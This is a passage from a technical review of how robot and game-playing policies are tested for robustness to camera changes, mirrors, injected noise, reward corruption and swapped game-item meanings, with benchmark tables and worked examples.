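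| pi0.5 | **78.4** | 96.2 | 94.1 | *CogACT2* |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 53.5 | 55.6 | *Leap-VLA* |
| Cosmos Policy | 75.8 | 96.5 | 88.9 | *CogACT2* |
| StellaVLA | 70.5 | 95.7 | 95.2 | *StellaVLA* |
| Policy with a local action frame | 69.7 | **98.3** | 93.3 | Yang, Zhao and colleagues |
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | 65.7 | 94.9 | 94.1 | Ma and colleagues |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 86.8 | 94.1 | *ΔWAM* |
| PLaW-VLA | 41.5 | 93.1 | 93.6 | *PLaW-VLA* |
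| X-VLA | 23.4 | 88.2 | **96.0** | *ΔWAM* |

X-VLA has the best background score and the worst camera score in the table, so an average over the factors would hide its main weakness. Cosmos Policy got a fairly good camera score without earlier training on robot data, which suggests that such training isn't essential. The policy in *X-World* (2026) accepts different numbers of cameras, but its success under camera changes was 3.8 points lower than its baseline's, so accepting different numbers of cameras isn't enough to make a policy handle camera changes well.

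Small differences in this table mean little. The camera score for pi0.5 is 75.4% in one report and 78.4% in another. The older pi0's score varies far more, from 13.8% in the original filtered results to 61.0% in a rerun; *ΔWAM* lists both. The faulty instructions that Clémente and colleagues found in the released benchmark may also have affected some scores. Totals need checking too, since *ΔWAM* reports a total of 87.8%, but its seven category scores, weighted by the number of tasks, give about 82.8%.

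Training on altered data nearly closes the camera gap. The policy in *ZimaBlue* (2026) improved from 58.1% to 95.4% under camera changes after training on the LIBERO-Plus training set. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on the same set, which raised its camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its lighting and background scores were already high and rose less, from 92.7% to 94.9% and from 91.0% to 93.9% respectively.

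These scores measure something different from those in the table. The training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by 5° on the sphere, so a policy could succeed by interpolating between nearby training viewpoints. The scores are useful if the experimenter knows roughly where the camera will be, but they are weak evidence of how the policy would perform with a camera far from the training viewpoints.

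Camera changes are also difficult for two-armed robots. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a similar benchmark for such robots, *ΔWAM* reports that six policies scored between 19.1% and 45.6% under camera changes. Its own policy fell from 92.2% to 19.1% under these changes, but only to 91.4% under new lighting.

### Reflective surfaces

A policy that scores well when backgrounds change may still fail on some new surfaces. A mirrored tabletop has the same shape as a wooden one and the recorded actions remain correct, but its reflection adds a second bowl to the image where there is nothing to grasp. Like moving the camera, this changes how the image relates to the correct action.

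*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on eight simulated tasks. The policies succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of trials without mirrors and in 4.2% to 47.5% with a mirrored tabletop. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controlled the robot through software tools, was the least affected, with its success rate falling from 65.0% to 47.5%. In a closer look at three tasks, the policy VPP2 closed and lifted an empty gripper in 95.6% of trials with the mirrored tabletop and in none without it.

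The group also placed upright mirrors beside the workspace. Because the robot can bump into the mirrors, the group used dull panels of the same shape as a control. In 120 matched comparisons with two mirrors, the policy Awomo-0.5 failed only with the mirrors in 42 cases and only with the panels in three. Reflections therefore caused most of the extra failures. Any study that adds a visual object to the scene could use this kind of control.

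On a real robot, pi0.5's success over four tasks fell from 77.5% to 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop.

### Isolated visual factors in reinforcement learning

Game environments take little compute, so researchers can train many agents and test each visual change separately. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a two-dimensional platform game in which an agent sees only the screen and has to run and jump to the right. Researchers can change how the game looks without changing its physics or rewards.

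They prove that this design isolates the effect of appearance. Let $O_\xi(o\mid s)$ be the probability that the game draws state $s$ as image $o$ under visual setting $\xi$. An agent that chooses action $a$ from image $o$ with probability $\pi(a\mid o)$ then behaves in state $s$ as

$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\sum_o \pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s)$$

Playing from images under setting $\xi$ gives the same distribution of states and actions as playing directly from the game's state with $\pi_\xi$. If only $\xi$ changes, a drop in success must come from the agent's response to the new images. The proof applies to agents that use only the current image.

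The researchers trained a small network from scratch by reinforcement learning and tested it on 34 pairs of training and test settings, with ten training runs for each pair. The table shows average success rates for each group of changes.

| What changed | Training appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness and hue | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
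| Colour of the level's layout | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Distracting shapes or characters | 81% | 56% |
| The agent's own appearance | 76% | 60% |

For each run, the group recorded the highest success rate reached during training, so a typical trained agent would probably do worse. A policy that ignores the screen and holds down "right" and "jump" succeeds 59% of the time, much more often than the trained agents did under the filters and lighting effects. The agents still covered most of the distance, so a score based on progress would have missed much of the drop in performance.

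Lighting changes did far more harm here than they did to the best robot policies, probably partly because the game agents had learned from a single appearance, while VLAs start from networks trained on huge numbers of varied images. Some of the game's changes were also extreme, such as shifting every hue by 180 degrees. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a trial with the same kind of agent, and they warn against treating the order as universal. KAGE-Bench doesn't vary perspective, so it can't test how its agents would cope with a moved camera.

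Training on several background colours made agents much better at handling new ones. Agents trained on a black background lost 98.9% of their success rate when the background was purple, lime or indigo, while those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 18.8%.

Altering the training images didn't always help. Adding random patches of colour improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs, though large gaps remained. With random cropping and resizing, the agents failed to learn the game at all. Cherepanov and colleagues think this is because cropping changes where a cliff appears on the screen, and the agents need that position to time their jumps.

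## How to inject noise into observations, actions and rewards

Guss and colleagues listed noise in observations, rewards and actions as one item in their proposal, but the three can enter at different points. Observation noise can be added to the training images, the test images or both. Action noise can corrupt the recorded actions that a policy learns from, or disturb the robot's movements during a test or a recording. Reward noise matters only during training, and only if the learner uses rewards. A claim such as "robust to 5% noise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which signal was changed and when.

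### Noise in the test images

LIBERO-Plus (Fei et al.) applies five kinds of noise to the images that a frozen policy receives. In the table, "spread" means a standard deviation in pixels.

| Noise | What it imitates | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Camera moving during the exposure | Radius 5, spread 2 | Radius 35, spread 20 |
| Gaussian blur | Lens out of focus | Spread 1 | Spread 10 |
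| Zoom blur | Lens zooming during the exposure | Copies enlarged up to 1.11 times, in steps of 0.01 | Copies enlarged up to 1.56 times, in steps of 0.03 |
| Fog | Haze | Density 0.5, decay rate 3.0 | Density 5.0, decay rate 1.3 |
| Glass blur | Textured glass | Spread 0.5, pixels displaced by 1, three rounds | Spread 2.5, pixels displaced by 5, one round |

Fei and colleagues call this category sensor noise, but none of the five adds the random speckle of a camera in poor light.

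The ten frozen policies lost an average of 40 percentage points, compared with 30 under new lighting and 62 with a changed camera. Losses ranged from 10 points for pi0-FAST to 70 for NORA. OpenVLA-OFT lost 20 points with its wrist camera, and the version without one lost 44. A single score covers all five types of noise, so the effects of fog and blur can't be separated.

LIBERO-Plus also put noise into training data. After further training on the altered demonstrations, OpenVLA-OFT's score under noise rose from 78.6% to 89.3%. The training noise had different parameters from the test noise but apparently came from the same five types, so the gain doesn't show that the policy could handle a new type. The training set also contained most of the other LIBERO-Plus changes, though not new starting poses for the robot, and those changes may have contributed to the gain.

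### Noise that changes every frame and noise that stays

An experimenter can draw new noise for each frame, or draw it once and keep it for the whole episode:

$$\text{each frame:}\;\; \tilde o_t=o_t+\varepsilon_t\qquad\qquad \text{each episode:}\;\; \tilde o_t=o_t+\varepsilon$$

Some errors change every frame, like grain in a dim image, while others stay constant, like a smear on the lens or a joint sensor that reads 2° too high. In a closed loop, errors that change every frame partly cancel but constant ones don't, as with the jittery and steady policies in the earlier example. An open-loop test may show the same shift for both.

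If a noise pattern stays fixed throughout a training demonstration, it identifies that recording, and a policy could learn to recall the motion recorded with that pattern. Drawing new noise for each frame removes this cue.

A disturbance can also begin partway through an episode. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 22 changes made before the episode and 20 made during it. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the object's target location was changed before the episode, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the episode. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when they were made before the episode and 60.8% when they were made during it. A late camera change leaves part of the episode undisturbed, which probably explains much of that difference.

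### Results at three severities

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frozen policies on LIBERO under 22 perturbations, each at three severities. Each perturbation had 200 episodes per severity, with the same starting states as 200 clean episodes. The table shows success rates in percent for three of the policies at weak, medium and strong severity. One of the three, TBD-VLA, generates actions in blocks.

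| Perturbation | Settings | pi0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97 | 92.5 | 95.5 |
| Random pixel noise | 1, 3, 5% of the brightness range | 74, 71.5, 70 | 64.5, 57.5, 56 | 65.5, 66.5, 66 |
| Motion blur | 5, 9, 15 pixels | 65, 34.5, 0.5 | 56, 26.5, 2 | 65.5, 66.5, 64.5 |
| Defocus blur | Spread of 0.5, 1.7, 4 pixels | 72.5, 27, 0 | 68, 37, 1.5 | 69, 69.5, 55.5 |
| Noise in the gripper's reported pose | 1, 3, 5 cm and 5, 10, 15° | 68.5, 48, 31 | 52, 24, 11.5 | 65, 39.5, 32.5 |
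| Noise in executed actions | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 on a normalised scale | 73, 73.5, 68.5 | 63.5, 59, 51 | 66, 68, 64 |
| Delayed actions | 1, 3, 5 steps | 72.5, 63.5, 35 | 59, 44, 14.5 | 65, 55, 42.5 |
| Dropped actions | 5, 10, 20% of steps | 73.5, 76.5, 72.5 | 64.5, 70, 64 | 70, 69, 66 |

The drop from the clean score to the scores at the weakest settings is suspiciously large. Pixel noise of 1% is barely visible, at about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, yet pi0.5's score fell 23 points. It fell nearly as much with mild JPEG compression. When objects were added to the table, the score rose from 75.5% with one extra object to 93% with five. The perturbed episodes may therefore have differed from the clean ones in some way besides the perturbation.

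One possible cause is the benchmark's limit of 220 steps per episode. Demonstrations of LIBERO's Long tasks, which are a quarter of the total, average 268 frames even without idle actions, so a limit that applied only to perturbed episodes would make many of these tasks impossible. This is only a guess. Chen and colleagues give a single limit for all models, and the 93% score with five extra objects doesn't fit the explanation.

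Running the noise code with its strength set to zero would show whether the code itself changes the score. This control is equivalent to an unmodified re-render, and the paper doesn't report one. Until someone runs it, comparisons between severities are safer than comparisons with the clean score. Raising pixel noise from 1% to 5% lowered pi0.5's score by 4 points, which could be chance, while stronger blur reduced its success to almost zero. The effect of blur depends on the policy, since motion blur barely affected TBD-VLA.

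Adding noise to the reported gripper pose can expose a policy that continues a memorised motion from the robot's own position, which altering camera images can't do. A policy that sensibly combines images and position readings may also fail with 5 cm of noise, so failure alone doesn't prove memorisation.

### Noise in the training images

Noise that badly disturbs a frozen policy may hardly affect a policy trained on it, and the reverse also happens. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) proposes a way to publish demonstrations that others can use to test policies but not to train them. In one of its experiments, random changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel raised a frozen SmolVLA policy's action error by 66%. A policy trained on the same noisy images succeeded in 73.8% of clean trials, compared with 74.2% for one trained on clean images.

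The group then computed noise of the same maximum size from the recorded actions. The frozen policy's error changed by only 3.8%, but a policy trained on images with this noise never succeeded. It had learned to predict the actions from the noise. Its error was 0.015 on noisy frames and 0.84 on clean ones.

An experimenter could create such a correlation by accident. For example, realistic motion blur gets stronger when the arm moves faster, so the amount of blur indicates the speed of the recorded action.

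Noise in the image doesn't affect a policy that doesn't use the image, and an experimenter could mistake this for robustness. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study with a real UR5 robot arm, OpenVLA's training loss quickly fell to zero and its action accuracy reached 1.0. Training on black images gave much the same results. A noise test therefore also needs a relevant change, such as a moved bowl.

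### Corrupted labels and disturbed movements

Let $\eta_t$ be noise added to the action at step $t$. An experimenter can add it to the recorded action, called the label, or to the movement that the robot executes:

$$\text{label noise:}\;\; (o_t,\;a_t+\eta_t)\qquad\qquad \text{execution noise:}\;\; s_{t+1}=f(s_t,\;a_t+\eta_t)$$

Label noise leaves the recorded images and states unchanged. A policy trained with a squared-error penalty learns the average action for each situation, so noise that averages zero largely cancels out if there are enough demonstrations, but a constant offset doesn't. In an open-loop test, noisy labels make every policy look worse than it is. With squared error, independent noise adds the same expected amount to the error under every visual setting, so it cancels out of the gap $G_A$.

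The command to open or close the gripper is more sensitive to noise, because one wrong value can make the robot drop the bowl. *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a small policy to copy OpenVLA's actions. OpenVLA's gripper commands contained 242 spurious flips in 8,223 frames, or about 3%. According to the paper, such noise can make a behavioural cloning policy oscillate or fail to learn the task.

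Execution noise changes every state that follows. Suppose a recording consists of relative movements and the experimenter replays it with 1 mm of random noise per step. After 100 steps the gripper is typically about 1 cm off, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The recorded actions don't correct for this, so the gripper may close beside the bowl. Such a replay measures how much error the recording tolerates. To measure how well a policy copes with the noise, the experimenter has to let the policy act and respond to it. State replay can't include execution noise.

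*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested frozen policies on LIBERO under 17 perturbations, including random noise, constant bias and sudden spikes in the executed actions. The success rate of pi0 fell to 52.4% at a noise level of 0.05 and to zero at 0.1. The paper concluded that actions are the most fragile part of the system, and attributed this to errors building up once a bad movement takes the robot outside its training data. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) makes a similar argument about noisy inputs and recommends judging policies by completed tasks.

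LIBERO-MOR's results look quite different. At nominal noise levels of 0.05 and 0.1, pi0.5 succeeded in 73.5% and 68.5% of trials, and the seven policies kept a larger share of their clean success rate under action perturbations than under visual ones. The two studies tested different policies and may also have scaled the noise differently. Reporting the disturbance in millimetres and degrees per step would make such results comparable. Neither ranking shows that policies are inherently more sensitive to noise in one signal, because 5% of an action's range has no natural equivalent in pixels (the later section on severity covers how to choose these scales).

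All seven policies in LIBERO-MOR did worse with delayed actions than with dropped ones. A dropped action became a zero movement, so the robot in effect paused and could then continue from the same position, whereas a delayed action was based on where the gripper had been several steps earlier.

### Recording demonstrations with noise

Execution noise can also improve training data if the demonstrator can correct for it during recording. In *DART* (2017), by Laskey, Lee and colleagues, the robot executes $a_t+\eta_t$ while the dataset stores the intended action $a_t$. If the noise pushes the gripper 1 cm left of its path, the demonstrator steers right at the next step. The recording then includes an example of recovering from that error, which a smooth demonstration would lack.

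The noise should resemble the errors that the trained policy will make. The method estimates them like this:

1. Collect some demonstrations and train a policy $\pi$.
2. Measure how its actions differ from the demonstrator's, including which errors tend to occur together:

$$\hat\Sigma=\operatorname*{mean}_t\,\big(\pi(o_t)-a_t\big)\big(\pi(o_t)-a_t\big)^{\top}$$

3. Multiply $\hat\Sigma$ by a chosen factor, because the policy will probably make larger errors when it acts on its own.
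4. Collect more demonstrations with Gaussian noise of that size and shape, then train again on everything.

Four people taught a real robot to push clutter aside to clear a path to a mustard bottle. With 40 demonstrations per method, the success rate was 49% for ordinary behavioural cloning, 79% with a factor of 3 and 72% with a factor of 6. The paper's "62% performance increase" is the relative gain from 49% to 79%. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the larger factor may have been too much for the human demonstrators.

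*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses when noise needs to be injected during recording. Many policies now predict several actions at once and execute them before using a new image. This limits the growth of errors if small disturbances die out by themselves. If disturbances grow instead, the paper shows that executing several actions at once is generally not enough, and injecting noise helps.

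Re-rendering an old recording can't add this benefit, because the demonstrator never saw the disturbance. In a simulator, a scripted expert could supply the missing corrections. For a wrist camera, the corrected actions that Zhou, Kim and colleagues calculate serve the same purpose. Re-rendering a DART-style recording by action replay requires executing the noisy commands and using the intended ones as labels, because executing the intended ones would produce a different path.

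### Rewards

Behavioural cloning never uses rewards, so randomising every reward in the dataset and training with the same random seed produces exactly the same policy, unless someone uses the rewards to decide which demonstrations to keep. An unchanged score therefore isn't evidence of robustness. Reward noise during a test corrupts the experimenter's scores but doesn't affect a frozen policy, unless the policy receives the reward as an input.

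Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states to look for a policy that would earn more than the recorded behaviour, without trying anything in the environment. Reward noise often does no serious harm here, even though the method learns from rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on rewards that were zero everywhere, random or the negative of the true ones. When the task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than behavioural cloning, and in some cases better than agents trained on the true rewards.

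The cause is a combination of the algorithms and the data. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning that they assume a bad outcome wherever the data contain no evidence. If $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and $\mu$ the distribution of recorded states and actions, such an algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c}(\pi)\le 0,\qquad c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\mu(s,a)=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

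where $V$ is the long-run total of the reward or cost. The constraint keeps the agent in situations that the dataset covers. The hopping robot's recordings stop when it falls, so an agent can only stay within the data for long by staying upright, which in this task mostly means hopping well. If every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, it hardly matters which one the wrong reward favours.

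The effect weakens when the data also show many ways of doing badly for a long time. In halfcheetah, a running task, every recording lasts 1,000 steps however poor the running is. Agents trained on it with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavioural cloning. On a halfcheetah dataset that mixed mediocre and expert running, their scores fell as the rewards differed more from the true ones.

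Expert data have the opposite property, because an agent that stays close to the data already does well. Most MineRL demonstrations are at expert level, so an offline agent trained on them might tolerate reward noise for this reason alone.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. Let $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{random}}$ and $J_{\text{negated}}$ be the agents' scores under the true reward, and $J^{*}$ an estimate of the best possible score. As long as the worst of the three is below $J^{*}$, they measure how much the data help by themselves as

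$$\frac{J^{*}}{J^{*}-\min(J_{\text{zero}},\,J_{\text{random}},\,J_{\text{negated}})}$$

If the best score is 100 and the worst of the three agents scores 80, the result is 5. If the worst agent scores only 20, the result is 1.25, and a test with noisy rewards on that dataset is much more informative.

Corrupting other parts of an offline dataset tends to harm agents more than corrupting the rewards. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) report that even algorithms built for corrupted data fail under difficult corruptions of the observations, or of several signals together. They improved two algorithms by searching for network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Their result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, because wrong rewards leave the recorded states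 and actions intact, so the agent can still stay close to them. Corrupted observations make it harder to tell which situations the data cover.

Studies of this kind need to report both the share of recorded steps they corrupt and the size of the noise, because large errors in a few steps may have quite different effects from small errors in all of them. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) uses one parameter for the share of steps and another for the largest shift, measured in standard deviations of the signal.

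### The same noise in different places

The invented gripper from the comparison of study designs covers 40% of the sideways distance to the perceived bowl at each step and must end within 2 cm of the bowl's centre. It always does so without noise. The experimenter adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

If the noise is in the bowl's perceived position and changes every frame, the gripper's error $e_t$ follows $e_{t+1}=0.6\,e_t+0.4\,\varepsilon_t$ and settles at a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the noise is in the executed movement, the error follows $e_{t+1}=0.6\,e_t+\eta_t$ and settles at 2.5 cm, because each disturbance moves the gripper by its full amount. For label noise, assume the policy averages 400 recorded actions for each situation, which reduces the noise to $2/\sqrt{400}=0.1$ cm. For reward noise, let the reward be minus the distance to the bowl in centimetres.

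| Where the 2 cm noise enters | Average shift in open-loop predictions | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|
| Test: perceived position, new draw each frame | 0.6 cm | 95% |
| Test: perceived position, one draw per episode | 0.6 cm | 68% |
| Test: executed movement, new draw each step | 0 cm | 58% |
| Training: recorded actions | 0.1 cm | About 100% |
| Training: rewards, with behavioural cloning | 0 cm | 100% |

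The open-loop test can't distinguish the two kinds of perception noise, although one causes about seven times as many failures as the other. It also shows no shift for either the most harmful noise in the table or the noise that has no effect.

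## How to swap the functions and meanings of game items

The 2019 MineRL proposal also included swapping the functions and meanings of game items. An experimenter could do this by reskinning items (changing how they look or what they are called), permuting them (shuffling which name goes with which function and rewriting the recording to match), or changing the recipes for making them. A reskinned recording needs no correction and a permuted one needs only new names, but changing a recipe can make the recorded actions wrong.

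### One pickaxe, three changes

Suppose a recording shows a Minecraft player making a wooden pickaxe. The player chops three logs, turns them into twelve planks, and turns two planks into four sticks. Four more planks make a crafting table. At the table, the player makes the pickaxe from three planks and two sticks. In MineRL's version of the game, the player chooses each crafting step from a list of commands.

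To reskin the game, the experimenter gives logs the texture of stone, or renames them "florps" in the inventory. The commands work as before, so the recorded actions are still correct, and state replay or packet replay can produce the new images. A new look can be meaningless, like a plain grey block, or misleading. If logs and stone swap textures, for example, mining what looks like stone yields wood.

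An experimenter might permute the game by calling planks "table", sticks "planks" and the crafting table "stick", both in the inventory and in the list of commands. A player who wants planks must now choose "table". The recording remains a correct demonstration if the experimenter renames its commands by the same rule.

An experimenter might change the crafting table recipe to require four sticks instead of four planks. The recorded table command still works, but it uses up all the sticks, so the recorded pickaxe command does nothing because the player needed to make more sticks first. State replay and packet replay would hide this fault by showing the pickaxe anyway. The recording is reliable only up to the first step that the new recipe affects, and the rest has to come from a new demonstration by a person or a scripted expert using the new recipe.

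| Game | Commands that make the pickaxe, after chopping | What to do with the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Original | planks, stick, table, pickaxe | Use it as it is |
| Reskinned | planks, stick, table, pickaxe | Render new images |
| Permuted | table, planks, stick, pickaxe | Rename its commands and inventory entries |
| Recipe changed | planks, stick, table, stick, pickaxe | Keep the part before the table and record a new ending |

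(Each planks command makes only four planks, so the player repeats it. The table shows it once.)

### What permuting can show

Let $\sigma$ be the renaming of commands and $\tau$ the matching renaming of game states. If $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that command $a$ takes the original game $M$ from state $s$ to state $s'$, the permuted game $M'$ follows

$$P'\big(\tau(s')\mid \tau(s),\,\sigma(a)\big)=P(s'\mid s,a)$$

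and pays the same rewards. Every policy for the original game has a counterpart that scores equally well in the permuted one, by choosing $\sigma(a)$ wherever the original policy would choose $a$.

For a learner that starts from scratch and treats names as arbitrary numbers, the two games are the same task. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the policy that a training method $\mathcal{A}$ produces from recordings $D$, let $D'$ be the renamed recordings, and let $J$ be the score. Averaged over training runs,

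$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{M}(\mathcal{A}(D))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[J_{M'}(\mathcal{A}(D'))\big]$$

If the score falls after retraining by more than chance allows, the cause must be something the learner had before it trained on the task. It may be prior knowledge, such as a pretrained language model's knowledge that sticks are made from planks, or an assumption in the learner's design that the change violates. For example, the design of a convolutional network assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, so scrambling the pixels would harm the network's performance even though no information is lost.

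A frozen policy is in a different position. At the first crafting step it has only logs, and the two games look identical. The right command is "planks" in the original game and "table" in the permuted one. A policy that chooses "planks" with probability $p$ can choose "table" with probability at most $1-p$, so its average success at this step over the two games is at most

$$\tfrac12\big[p+(1-p)\big]=\tfrac12$$

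A policy that always chooses correctly in the original game is certain to choose wrongly after the swap, however well it has learned to craft, so its failure isn't evidence of memorisation. For a fair test, the experimenter has to give the policy the new rules in writing, or let it try commands and remember what happened.

### The MineRL 2020 obfuscation

The MineRL organisers changed the labels of items and actions for the 2019 evaluation to discourage hand-coded knowledge of Minecraft, but the new labels still carried meaning (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). For 2020, the organisers replaced the labelled inventory and actions with lists of 64 numbers.

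A network called an encoder, $g_\theta$, turns each action into such a list, and a decoder, $f_\theta$, turns it back. The teams received recordings with encoded actions. When a team's agent output 64 numbers, the decoder converted them into an action in the game. A second encoder and decoder did the same for the inventory. The organisers trained each pair to minimise

$$L_X(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_X}\Big[d_X\big(f_\theta(g_\theta(y)),\,y\big)+H\big(g_\theta(y),Z\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{Unif}(Z)}\Big[H\big(f_\theta(z),X\big)\Big]$$

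Here $X$ is the set of original actions (or inventories), $P_X$ is the distribution from which the organisers sampled them, and $Z=[-1,1]^{64}$ is the range of allowed codes. The reconstruction loss $d_X$ is the squared difference for continuous values, such as camera turns, and the cross-entropy for discrete ones, such as crafting commands. The range loss $H$ is zero inside the allowed range and grows linearly outside it. For the codes it is

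$$H(z,Z)=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\max\big(0,\;|z_i|-1\big)$$

The reconstruction loss makes the code reversible, so an encoded "craft planks" decodes to "craft planks". The range loss on $g_\theta(y)$ keeps every number in the code between −1 and 1. The last term makes any list of numbers in that range decode to a valid action, at least approximately, so an untrained agent that outputs random numbers still does something the game allows. Guss and colleagues trained the networks until the error was at most $10^{-12}$. They also planned a new encoding for the later round, so that teams couldn't reuse a code they had already worked out.

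With this encoding, a team could no longer write a rule such as "if the inventory contains a log, craft planks". But a good deal of meaning remained:

- The encoder didn't touch the 64-by-64-pixel image, so the agent could still learn to recognise trees by sight.
- The rewards were readable. An agent earned 1 point for its first log, 2 for planks, 4 for a stick, 4 for a crafting table and 8 for a wooden pickaxe. Its running total of 1, 3, 7, 11 or 19 therefore revealed how far it had got, and several teams trained separate policies for stages defined by this total.
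- The recorded actions formed clusters. Teams grouped similar codes with a standard method called K-means and let the agent choose among the cluster centres, which gave them back a menu of actions without names. Two entries used 120 and 150 clusters.
- The teams knew that the game was Minecraft. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge influenced the submissions, for instance in the choice of methods that divide the task into stages.

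The encoding spreads every action across 64 numbers instead of just permuting the actions, so a network may find it harder to learn even if it has no prior knowledge to lose. One team reported that training directly on the encoded actions failed until the team grouped the actions into clusters. Lost prior knowledge is therefore only one possible reason for a learner to do worse on encoded actions. Shuffling the order of a plain list of commands is a cleaner test.

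### Hiding meanings without changing the rules

An experiment on people gives the clearest measure of how much familiar meanings help. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy and spikes. They drew several versions of the game and recruited 120 people to play each one, without telling them the goal.

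| How the game looked | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects with misleading looks, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| No two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All these cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

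Removing the items' meanings added 2.5 minutes to the time people took, and replacing them with false ones added another 1.8. A version with meaningless items is worth including, because testing only misleading items would mix these two effects. The average for the version that took people 20 minutes may be too low, because many gave up before finishing it.

The altered games might also have been harder to see clearly. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner from scratch on similar versions of a smaller game. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised platforms made no significant difference to its learning, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when things with the same function no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which tends by design to treat similar patches of the image alike. Researchers using a permutation test can mistake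 this kind of design assumption for prior knowledge. Dubey and colleagues averaged only over training runs that finished the game, so their comparison could miss a change that made the learner fail more often.

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) removed the meaning from text adventures, games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. They trained a reinforcement learning agent on 12 of these games, including *Zork I*. In the altered condition, they replaced each description and each command with its own fixed list of random numbers. Descriptions that differed by one word then had nothing in common, so the agent could tell situations apart but could not detect similarities between them.

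The learner did no worse with random numbers, averaging 25% of the maximum score, versus 21% with the real text. With only three training runs per game, the difference could easily be chance. When it received only the current location's name instead of the full description, its average fell to 12%. It evidently needed to tell situations apart but not to understand them. Yao and colleagues explain that it trained and played in the same game and chose from a short list of valid commands, so it could memorise which commands earned points in which situations.

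Meanings were more useful in a new game. Yao and colleagues trained one version of the learner on *Zork I* with the extra task of working out which command had led from one description to the next. They then froze the part of the network that processes text and trained the rest briefly on *Zork III*. This version scored about 1 point, compared with 0.3 for the version with random numbers. The version whose text processing was trained without the extra task did worse than the one with random numbers. *Zork III* has only 7 points and this is a single pair of games, so the evidence is thin. But it suggests testing for the use of meaning on games the learner hasn't played, since memorised commands are no help there. Training on both representations at once may be better still. In *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022), adding a non-semantic representation to the same learner's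 normal text input raised its scores by 29% across games.

### Changing the rules without making the game unplayable

Changing the recipes can make a game impossible. If chopping wood required a wooden pickaxe, nobody could make the pickaxe. *Mars*, which alters the rules of a two-dimensional survival game called Crafter, uses a program to search the tree of prerequisites for such deadlocks. Other programs check that the player can reach every material and that the world contains enough of it. Finally, skilled Crafter players tried the altered worlds. After five practice episodes, they earned rewards of 16 to 18 in a game with 22 achievements.

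Mars changes three kinds of rule. Terrain changes might make lava safe to walk on, survival changes might make cows attack, and task changes might make stone yield diamonds or make a crafting table require them. The next table gives average rewards, at about one point per achievement. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learner that starts from scratch. The frozen version trained only on the original game, while the retrained version practised for a million steps in each altered world. The last column shows results for a GPT-4 agent that reasoned in words before each action and had no practice.

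| What changed | DreamerV3, frozen | DreamerV3, retrained | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| Terrain | 5.3 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| Tasks | 3.0 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Terrain and survival | 3.8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Terrain and tasks | 3.5 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Survival and tasks | 2.2 | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| All three | 1.2 | 5.1 | 0.7 |

Changing a recipe changes the task, so an agent retrained from scratch in the altered game can also score lower. Its score helps show how much harder the altered world is. In the world with new survival and task rules, the frozen policy lost 9.3 points and retraining recovered 7.4 of them, so most of the loss came from applying the old rules. In the world with all three changes, retraining recovered less than half of the loss. Each row describes a single world, so the table can't show, for example, that terrain changes are generally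 easier than task changes.

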